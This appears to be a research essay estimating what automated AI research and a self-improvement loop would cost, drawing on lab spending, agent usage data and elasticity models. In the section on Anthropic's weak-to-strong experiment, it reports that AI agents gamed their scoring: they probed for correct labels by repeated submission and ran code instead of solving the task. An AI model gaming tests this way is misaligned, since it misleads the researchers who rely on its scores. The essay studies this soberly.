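### Two predictions from 2022

Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research gradually, while it was also becoming useful in the rest of the economy. He predicted that large laboratories would build the most powerful systems, including those that gave impressive demonstrations of faster AI research, with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars and probably more. He thought clever ways of applying large models might cut the computation needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, but not by a hundred. He therefore expected much of the profit to go to companies that trained large models or built large computing clusters. Byrnes, by contrast, guessed that a single graphics card might be enough.

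Christiano also predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, technically similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median estimate was about $1 trillion. If he is right, chips will have very profitable other uses just when the self-improvement loop becomes powerful, so the opportunity cost of running it will be high.

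The budget prediction has held up well. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, which R&D World found was more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent.

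These sums cover much more than training one model. By a rough estimate, final training runs alone cost Anthropic about $450 million or more in six months. This assumes that at least half of its $8.945 billion computing bill went to research, and that final training runs took a tenth of the research spending, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. Even this narrower figure falls within the range Christiano gave as his minimum. But in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that cheaper open models, such as DeepSeek's, were not too far behind the leaders in quality.

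It is too early to judge the prediction about revenue, because it applies only once AI has doubled the pace of research. Todd estimated in the spring that AI had made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's research accelerated over the past year, mostly because of AI.

Revenue is already approaching the lower end of Christiano's range. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. By 31 October, Anthropic's rate alone was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Adding OpenAI's August figure gives more than $120 billion. Christiano was predicting value, which is normally higher than revenue because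 customers seldom pay as much as a product is worth to them. Other companies sell AI too, so the total value may already be in the hundreds of billions.

Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew by about a quarter in the three months to the end of October. If both companies grew at that pace, their combined revenue would pass $200 billion around the middle of 2027. A doubling of research speed in 2027 would then fit Christiano's minimum comfortably, but his median of $1 trillion would look too high unless the value to customers was several times what they paid.

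### How much money a large prize attracts

The obvious objection is that a trillion-dollar prize will attract enough money to pay for the attempt. Anthropic's finances support this. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, most of it in the previous six months, and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could pay for the hypothetical $50 billion loop twice without borrowing, and have money left over.

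Anthropic is also becoming less dependent on investors and can pay for part of the loop out of sales. Parekh calculates that it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025, but 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first quarterly operating profit in the period the filing covers. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, says the company was profitable again in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs.

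Its managers have also shown that they will accept a high opportunity cost, by putting most of their computing power into research when chips were scarce and customers were paying several times what it cost to serve them. Anthropic has since reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Reports on its October filing gave smaller totals, from $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to about $800 billion (Parekh). All of these totals are many times the cost of the loop in the example, though most of the chips will be used for other work.

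Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's borrowing that finance is unlikely to limit the leading companies in the near term. The evidence is much less encouraging for smaller projects, because Anthropic has fast-growing sales and powerful suppliers. The leaders' purchases also leave fewer chips for everyone else. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if the top two companies have 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and expand it a third faster than the world total grows, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

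The cost of the loop may therefore affect how many projects run it, but not whether any do. In the invented example, a cost of $50 billion would keep the follower out, but the leader would go ahead at any cost below $300 billion.

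## What an automated researcher costs to run

On the earlier assumptions, a thousand automated researchers would cost about $10 million for 100 days, or $100 a day each. That price assumes a copy can do a researcher's work while writing ten tokens a second. If the same work took a hundred times as many tokens, each researcher would cost $10,000 a day, and the total would be $1 billion, as much as the training run that produced them. METR (2026) values the time of people who are good at speeding up AI training at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day, which is between the two daily costs.

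A model may need many more tokens because it reasons before it answers. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of intermediate steps, and the models usually do better on hard problems when they write more steps. A project pays for this reasoning on every task.

### Thinking for longer

Developers can therefore make an AI more capable either by spending more on training or by letting it reason for longer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) works out what happens if most further progress comes from longer reasoning. If each task takes a hundred times as much inference compute, a project that could have run 100,000 copies of the AI on its training chips could run only 1,000. The project could instead keep all 100,000 and let each work a hundred times more slowly, but it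 would get no more work done in a day.

Whether to train a better model or let the existing one reason for longer depends on how many copies the project wants to run. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that multiplying inference compute by ten can improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by three to ten. Suppose the training figure is five and the original training run cost $1 billion. The larger run would cost an extra $4 billion, once. Longer reasoning would add nine times the existing running cost for as long as the copies worked. For a thousand copies, that is an extra $90 million every 100 days, which would take about twelve years to reach $4 billion. For 100,000 copies, it is $9 billion every 100 days, which would pass $4 billion in about 44 days. This comparison leaves out the higher running cost of a model with more training, which is often larger. But it suggests that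 a project should let its model reason for longer unless it wants an enormous workforce, in which case it should train a better model.

Ord concludes that the first AI systems to match humans might cost more than human labour. If they were cheap from the start, their owners could deploy them at a large profit and spend it on chips to run more copies. But each tenfold increase in reasoning could raise the cost of using them by up to ten times, which would delay this expansion. A project could then have an AI that does a typical researcher's work and still find it cheaper to hire people.

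The extra cost would vary across a researcher's tasks. A project might use 1,000 times as much computation on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple, intuitive task. According to Ord, longer reasoning helps most when there is an objective way to check the answer, or when the task takes people a long time and rewards methodical thought. Making code run faster fits that description well, but more tokens may not help much in choosing which of several vague ideas deserves a month of work.

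Ord's scenario also assumes that gains from training become small, with models staying near the level of GPT-5 except when they reason for longer. That has not happened at OpenAI. Its researchers said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, keeps producing gains, the project will pay only once for some of the first automated researchers' ability.

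### How long the extra cost lasts

Developers can sometimes train a model to immediately give answers that it previously needed long reasoning to reach. This is called distillation. The 2017 program AlphaGo Zero used it to learn the game of Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves but took much more computation. The developers trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, then ran the search with the improved network and repeated the process. Within 36 hours, the program played better than the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

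After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best humans. Without any search, the final network was still rated 3,055, which is professional level. Distillation had therefore made it possible to play very well with little computation, but search still added more than 2,000 points. If language models behave similarly, an AI researcher that doesn't use long reasoning might be good and cheap to run, while the best one would remain expensive.

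Ord is unsure whether repeated distillation would work for language models. It might soon stop producing gains, or need a larger model at each step, and as of October 2025 he had not seen a laboratory use the full process successfully. If it works, the project saves inference compute on every later task but uses more compute for training.

Running costs also fall for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, although the drop varied by task. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Emberson and Roodman measured more recently, a researcher costing $10,000 a day would cost about $770 a day a year later, less than the $1,200 for a person. Some of the fall in prices may come from competition, which reduces the seller's profit without saving any computation. A company that runs its own models on its own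 chips gains only from the savings in computation.

These trends describe the price of a fixed level of ability. A project trying to stay ahead will usually want to use its newest model, and will find more work for that model as it improves. The project's total bill can therefore rise quickly even while older models get cheaper.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

At the start of 2026, median use of coding agents among OpenAI's researchers was modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) disclosed in September that by mid-August the median had passed $600 a day per researcher and the 90th percentile had passed $7,000. Fortune (2026) wrote that a few people seemed comfortable managing many agents at once, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly.

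OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November. The median cost in October was $2,400 per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports costs of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year at the median and up to $5.75 million for the heaviest users.

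The median researcher's use rose about fourfold in roughly two months. Luke Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the same pace by fitting growth curves whose slope could change at certain dates. This pace cannot continue for long. After another year of monthly doubling, the median researcher would use almost $10 million a day at list prices. Over a year of 250 working days, about twenty such researchers would use as much as the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on all its computing in 2026.

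The $600,000 a year values the usage at OpenAI's API prices, which are what outside developers pay to use its models. Those prices can be far above the cost of the computation, so an automated researcher could cost OpenAI much less to run. Anthropic takes in more than five dollars for every dollar it spends on computing for customers. If OpenAI does too, the usage costs it less than $120,000 a year in computing. The $600,000 figure is still relevant if OpenAI could have sold the same chip time to customers, but a researcher who does not pay for tokens may use them on work that no customer would have paid for.

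The agents also work under human supervision. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their typical daily peak. These figures don't measure how much useful work the agents produced. According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks over the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When they discussed ideas from GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, they credited those ideas to people.

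OpenAI calls its current system an automated research intern, meaning it can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects, so some of the usage comes from people who are not scientists.

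One of OpenAI's surveys allows a rough estimate of what a researcher-equivalent costs. The median of 101 respondents would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Suppose this means that six people with agents are as useful as ten without them. The agents then replace four people, or two thirds of a researcher for each of the six who remain. If each of the six uses $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, a researcher-equivalent costs $3,600 a day, or $900,000 a year. If list prices are five times the cost of computing, the computation costs about $180,000 a year.

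The true figure could be quite different. Some people use so much that average usage is probably well above the median, which would make a researcher-equivalent more expensive. People may also misjudge how much agents help them. METR points to evidence that people working with AI can sometimes do worse than people working alone. But there are some signs that agents do replace human labour. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at the sessions where specialist teams help researchers fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

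If the estimate is roughly right, a thousand researcher-equivalents would cost $900 million a year at list prices, less than 2 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. For a company of that size, this is close to the "almost nothing extra" that optimists predict. A start-up with $50 million could pay for about 55 researcher-equivalents for a year if it spent nothing on experiments or training. But people direct these agents, and nobody can yet buy the same work without that direction.

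### What a finished task costs

Agents have become more reliable as they have taken on more work. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. OpenAI's estimates for the earlier part of the year also rely on an AI system to judge whether each task succeeded, and they leave out uncertain cases.

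The success rate can affect costs more than the price of tokens does. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, which costs $450 at $150 an hour. An agent's attempt costs $50, and the person spends half an hour, worth $75, explaining the task and checking the result. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. The average cost is then:

50 + 75 + (chance of failure × 450)

At March's success rate of 23 percent, this comes to about $470, slightly more than it costs to do the task without an agent. At October's 46 percent, it comes to about $370. Free inference would save only another $50, while raising the success rate to 79 percent would save about $150.

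Working unassisted, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). With the same invented costs, a three-hour task would average about $220 for monitoring and $460 for serving code. The agents' weak record on serving code, their weakest, matters because better serving code is one of the main ways to run more copies on the same chips, which would directly lower the agents' own running cost. Agents may still contribute a lot to this work with human help.

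The example assumes that the person can recognise a failure in half an hour. If a faulty result gets through and spoils a week of later experiments, the attempt costs much more than $50. A project that removes its human researchers must catch such errors another way, either by using more inference compute on checking or by repeating experiments.

### Nine agents and one research problem

Research can be very cheap when a program can grade the result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which nine AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

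The weaker model had half a billion parameters and the stronger one had four billion. In the main test, they had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The weaker model acted as teacher and labelled the training examples, but it made mistakes, and a student that learns from the labels can pick up the mistakes too. Wen and colleagues measured how much of this damage a method could repair:

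gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The best score here is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60 and the best score was 80, a student that scored 75 would have recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 0.97 within five days. They proposed ideas, trained models to test them, and shared code and findings in a common forum. Together they worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. That total includes their experiments, which were cheap because each training run of the small student took less than two hours.

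Two people working eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour would cost $16,800, about as much as the agents, which achieved a far better result. But the comparison favours the agents, because they had 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the people spent perhaps 112 hours adjusting methods from earlier papers. Human labour for 800 hours would have cost $120,000, before the cost of any experiments, and nobody knows what people would have found.

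The $18,000 also leaves out the human work that made the experiment possible. Researchers built the tests, removed patterns that would have given away the answers, and gave the agents different research directions. In a separate run without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. Nine copies of the same model are less varied than nine people with different training, so adding copies may mostly produce more of the same ideas.

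The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they sometimes found the correct label by changing one answer and checking whether the score went up. On coding questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked instead of learning from the weaker model. The human researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and new ones appeared even after they patched the tests. They therefore used only the chat data for the main contest and kept mathematics and coding for checking whether the ideas worked elsewhere.

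They tried two of the agents' ideas there, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, while the other failed on code. They then tried another of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and different chat data. It improved the score by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they adapted the idea poorly, and they had tried only one simple way of eliciting the larger model's preferences.

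Agents costing $22 an hour produced a striking result on the original problem but no measurable improvement in a production model. The experiment is good evidence that agents can do cheap research when the goal is easy to score, but much weaker evidence about the cost of improving a frontier model. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and testing it on the large one costs more than coming up with it did.

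### From copies to progress

METR has tried to measure the cost of progress more directly. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The comparison includes the dollar cost of tokens, wages and experiments, so an agent that uses a lot of hardware doesn't look more efficient than it is.

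METR applied this to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. Answers from two prolific contributors implied that each further 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, which METR estimated would cost roughly $2,500. METR then ran six agents on a version that trained in 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR tested them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR estimated horizons of only $0 to $3,000 across the agents. A person would produce an improvement of about 1.2 percent for $3,000, so on this problem the best agents were worth using only for small gains.

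Running an agent twice may not double the improvement. METR explains why by comparing the work to apple picking. A short picker may gather the low apples faster than a tall one, but a second short picker will find few left. If agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, additional copies increase the cost much faster than the improvement.

The result is limited because METR tested models that were current in July 2026, and developers have since released better ones. METR's estimate of human costs is also rough, and it tested agents working alone, whereas OpenAI's researchers work alongside their agents. Agents' returns may also eventually stop falling faster than people's. The two cost curves would then never cross, and METR notes that many definitions would count this as automated AI research if it held across the field.

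A larger workforce would not make progress proportionally faster. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that limits on dividing work among millions of virtual researchers, coordinating them and recombining their results could cap progress. Aschenbrenner forecasts a tenfold speed-up from a million times the effort, which implies 100,000 times as much effort for each unit of progress. A company may be able to afford that if each researcher-equivalent costs a dollar a day, but no company could at the $3,600 a day suggested by OpenAI's survey.

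The optimists do not need a workforce that large, and running costs are falling quickly. But cheaper copies can reduce only part of the total cost. In most of METR's runs, experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 percent of the cost, partly because the agents had constant access to powerful chips and used them wastefully. If a run costs $10,000 and $8,000 of that is for experiments, making the AI researcher free saves $2,000.

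## What experiments and new training runs cost

Experiments are expensive because researchers usually test a change to a model by training one with that change. The cost depends on how many chips each researcher uses. At $2 per chip-hour, running 2,000 chips all year costs 2,000 × $2 × 24 × 365, or about $35 million. That is almost 40 times the $900,000 a year that a researcher-equivalent might cost at OpenAI's list prices, so even a free AI researcher would reduce the combined cost by less than 3 percent.

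A leading company with a few hundred researchers could give each of them 2,000 chips. Half of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would have been enough for about 425 people. At that rate, a million automated researchers would need 2 billion chips, far more than exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, which puts the world total at the equivalent of roughly 11 to 17 million H100s. If one project controlled all of it, each of its million researchers would have fewer than 20 chips.

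A project with very cheap researchers would have few chips for each of them, and they might spend much of their time waiting. Suppose a human team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI agents write the code ten times as fast, 100 days of work takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the team would still spend 50 days waiting. To go faster still, it would have to buy more chips or learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

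### How AI companies divide their chips

In 2024, OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research computing budget on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

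Epoch AI has separate figures for the cost of serving customers. Combining the two sets gives a rough division of each company's computing bill:

| Company | Experiments and other research | Final training runs | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 66% | 7% | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60%, including final training | not known separately | 40% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 61% | 18% | 21% |
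| Z.ai, 2025 | 84% | 12% | 5% |

The percentages are rounded, and those for the Chinese companies combine slightly different periods. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures rely on press reports, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimate somewhat speculative. Research seems to have taken a larger share at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when serving customers accounted for less than a third of the bill.

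Developing a model therefore costs far more than its final training run. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, a $1 billion run comes with more than $9 billion of other research computing, and at MiniMax's, with about $3.4 billion. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can skip some experiments because it can learn what worked from publications, rumours or the leaders' own models. MiniMax fits this explanation, since Anthropic says it collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai's proportions are close to OpenAI's, and so are MiniMax's if its video models are left out. Three companies are also too few to confirm the idea.

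These are also shares of spending, not of computation performed. Chips used for experiments sit idle more often than those used for a final training run, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix bugs. Automated researchers who watched every job around the clock might put some of that idle time to use without buying more chips.

A project that needs more chips at short notice may have to pay well above the average price. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing bought on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals, though it also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. If short-term chips cost $4 an hour each, giving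 one researcher 2,000 of them for a year would cost about $70 million.

### How easily labour can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the price of chip time halves relative to researchers' pay, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much chip time per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only about 1.4 times as much. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the company spends a growing share of its budget on whichever becomes cheaper. When it is below 1, they are complements, and that share shrinks.

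A standard formula with equal weights on the two inputs gives the speed of research:

speed = (½C^a + ½L^a)^(1/a), where a = 1 − 1/elasticity

C is experiment compute and L is labour. Both start at 1, then L rises to 1,000 while C stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, a is −1 and the speed is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. At an elasticity of 2, a is ½ and the speed is (0.5 + 15.8)², or about 266.

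| Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 266 | none |

The formula that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt has slightly different weights and an elasticity of exactly 1, so it sets no limit on how much speed can increase as researchers are added. Any elasticity below 1 would set such a limit.

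Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the company's staff numbers, average pay, research compute and the price of renting the chips it probably used. They calculated how research compute per employee changed as chip time became cheaper relative to pay.

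When they measured research compute in arithmetic operations, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which would make chips and labour easy to substitute for each other. They then adjusted for the growing size of the companies' models by measuring compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its newest model, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

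Both results come from the same history. Computation became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies moved so much of their spending to chips that they seemed able to replace people with chips. But their models also grew, so the price of a nearly full-scale experiment rose faster than pay. Since the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on chips even as these experiments became more expensive, they probably could not do without the experiments.

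Which result applies depends largely on whether researchers must test ideas at nearly full scale. Whitfill and Wu think the 2.58 estimate rests on better data, but if that calculation were right, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer. They also warn that they had to guess much of the pay data and the mix of chips, counted some staff who do no research, and treated all researchers as equally able.

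Research compute is their least reliable figure. They relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so the −0.10 could be badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later estimates suggest that the ratio differs a lot between companies, and it may also change over time. Epoch AI has noted that the growth of training runs slowed while companies kept adding chips, which leaves more computing power relative to the size of a run.

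Whitfill and Wu conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is implausible if chips and labour are complements. If they are substitutes, its plausibility depends on the returns to research. Their data are too weak to establish which case holds, but the gap between their estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 shows how much the answer depends on the size of the experiments researchers need.

### Getting more from each experiment

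Before this study, sceptics had to use an elasticity estimated in other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used one of about 0.7, which comes from American manufacturing and would limit AI progress to five or six times its present speed. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates typically come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated research could multiply labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of giving a factory more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

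Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He bases this estimate on how much faster progress would be with unlimited superintelligent researchers and today's chips. He finds it implausible that progress would top out below ten times its present speed, and somewhat implausible that it would top out below 30 times. This is a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

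A project could save money by testing ideas on smaller models first. Testing a thousand ideas at a thousandth of full scale costs as much as one full-scale test. If the project then repeats the best three at full scale, it pays for the equivalent of four large experiments instead of a thousand. Cheap labour is especially useful here, because writing the code for a small experiment often takes longer than running it.

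The saving disappears if small experiments give the wrong answers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies were asked how much this approach would help. One expected experiments to finish 5 percent faster, another 15 to 20 percent faster, and a third expected a tenfold speed-up. One researcher warned that some techniques work only on large models. Training on human feedback, for example, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Conversely, Anthropic's automated researchers found a method that did well on a small model but barely helped Claude Sonnet 4. Small tests can probably save a lot of money on routine improvements, but they may miss ideas that only work at scale, and a project still needs large tests to confirm the results.

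Researchers could also choose better experiments. Two interviewees thought better design would speed up experiments by only 10 to 15 percent, while two others thought it could make them at least twice as fast. If a few experiments are worth far more than all the rest, as one interviewee suspected, choosing well could make a very large difference. But another said that many people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve.

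An AI that matches a typical researcher could think longer about each choice, but it would not start with the judgement of the best people in the field. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. OpenAI's staff were still criticising their agents' research judgement in November 2026. Much of the gain from better choices may therefore come only after self-improvement has produced better AI researchers, so it would do little to lower the cost of the first rounds.

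Davidson's reply about efficiency could apply from the start. If new algorithms halve the computation needed, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability, so experiments become more plentiful along with labour. A sceptic can answer that the number of useful experiments the project can run won't rise if it uses its better algorithms to build a more capable model and has to test new ideas near that model's scale.

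There is some historical support for Davidson's view. Over the ten years before he wrote, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so fewer experiments could be run at close to full scale. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it did not. But AI companies also gained many more researchers and chips in those years, which may have made up for having fewer large experiments. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from experiments well below full scale, but weaker evidence that progress would stay fast if the supply of chips stopped growing.

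Some improvements need few large experiments. Researchers can write better instructions for a model, give it better tools, or fine-tune it, which means training an existing model a little further. One interviewee said that fine-tuning uses a small fraction of a company's chips and is limited more by a shortage of talent. Davidson argues that the self-improvement loop needs only one such route to remain available. Nobody knows how much improvement these routes could produce before a project needed a new base model.

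The interviewees also estimated the combined effect of all this. They imagined that AI had replaced each employee of their company with 30 copies running 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, the company got the chips to run the copies for free, and its other computing power kept growing at the usual rate. The interviewers summarised the answers as a 2 to 20 times speedup in progress. The most optimistic researcher expected 60 years of progress in three years, while the most cautious expected ten years of progress to take four or five. Another thought the company could make three years of progress in under four months, but would need three or four years to make ten years of progress.

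In the equal-weights formula, if 900 times the labour makes progress 2 to 20 times as fast, the elasticity is between 0.5 and about 0.93. Even the most optimistic answer would therefore make chips and labour complements. The true elasticity could be higher if many copies duplicated each other's work, because the effective increase in labour would then be less than 900-fold. The interviewers found all five people through professional contacts, and say the group probably represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The five answered before agents did much AI research. One of them predicted that the company would use some of its agents to earn money for more chips.

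Davidson thinks a shortage of chips would probably have little effect early in the loop but could slow it later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone will multiply the effective computation used in training by at least 100,000 within a year. The choice between his two preferred elasticities matters even early on. With 1,000 times the labour, research runs 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it runs about 20 and 316 times as fast, respectively.

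His replies are about how much progress a project gets from its chips, which it must pay for either way. You puts Anthropic's computing bill at close to $40 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. If two thirds of that goes on research, the research bill is about $27 billion a year, or $270 billion over ten years. If automated researchers made the work ten times as fast on the same chips, the project would get the same ten years of progress in one year, for $27 billion plus the cost of running the automated researchers. Progress would be far cheaper, but a project would still need $27 billion for the year to move at that speed.

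### Training the successor

A project does not have to train a new model from scratch in every round of self-improvement, because some discoveries help the existing model at once, such as a way to run it with less precise arithmetic. Fine-tuning takes longer than applying a discovery like that, but it costs much less than a full training run. Denain and Wu think that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai either released their largest models or made their private ones by giving released models a little extra training.

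A new generation does not always need a bigger training run. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again, though perhaps not for long.

A project that has to start again also loses time. In 2025 a company typically released a new frontier model every one to two years, so a training run of about three months was a modest part of the cycle, and researchers could keep working during it. If automated researchers work ten times as fast, they can do 18 months of research in less than two months, and the training run becomes the slower step.

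In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Davidson estimates the delay caused by retraining. He roughly estimates that, once AI does all the research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the project must also halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation instead of training a better one. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining matters much more when the feedback is very strong, because a project that would otherwise have needed only one doubling now needs two.

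This calculation assumes that training runs get steadily shorter as research speeds up. Davidson also built a simple simulation in which full automation arrives suddenly, just after a 100-day training run. By then, software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The simulated project uses half of its chips to find better algorithms and half to retrain. The simulation ends when the AI's ability becomes infinite, which represents whatever limit the real process would reach. With one set of assumptions, this takes about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days instead of 100, the process takes 10 months with retraining.

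The extra time costs money because the project needs its chips for longer. In the earlier example, a 100-day training run cost $1 billion, or $10 million a day. At that rate, the 5 months without retraining would cost about $1.5 billion, and the 16 months with it about $4.9 billion. If the project started with a 30-day run on chips that cost the same per day, the total would be about $3 billion. A real company would spend more, because it uses many chips besides those in its largest training run.

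More frequent training runs would also take up more of the research budget. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024 and $4.5 billion on the rest of its research computing. If it had trained six times as many successors of the same size, the final runs would have cost $3 billion, or 40 percent of the new total. Using twice as many chips to finish each run in half the time would not reduce this cost. Better algorithms that halved the computation would cut it to $1.5 billion, but the project would then be using the efficiency gain to save time and money rather than to make its new models more capable.

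## Whether each round of improvement pays for the next

When AI researchers find a more efficient algorithm, their project can run more AI researchers on the same chips, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. If the extra researchers more than make up for this, each round of self-improvement takes less time than the last and so uses less chip time. Otherwise, the project has to keep adding chips to maintain its pace, even if the researchers cost almost nothing.

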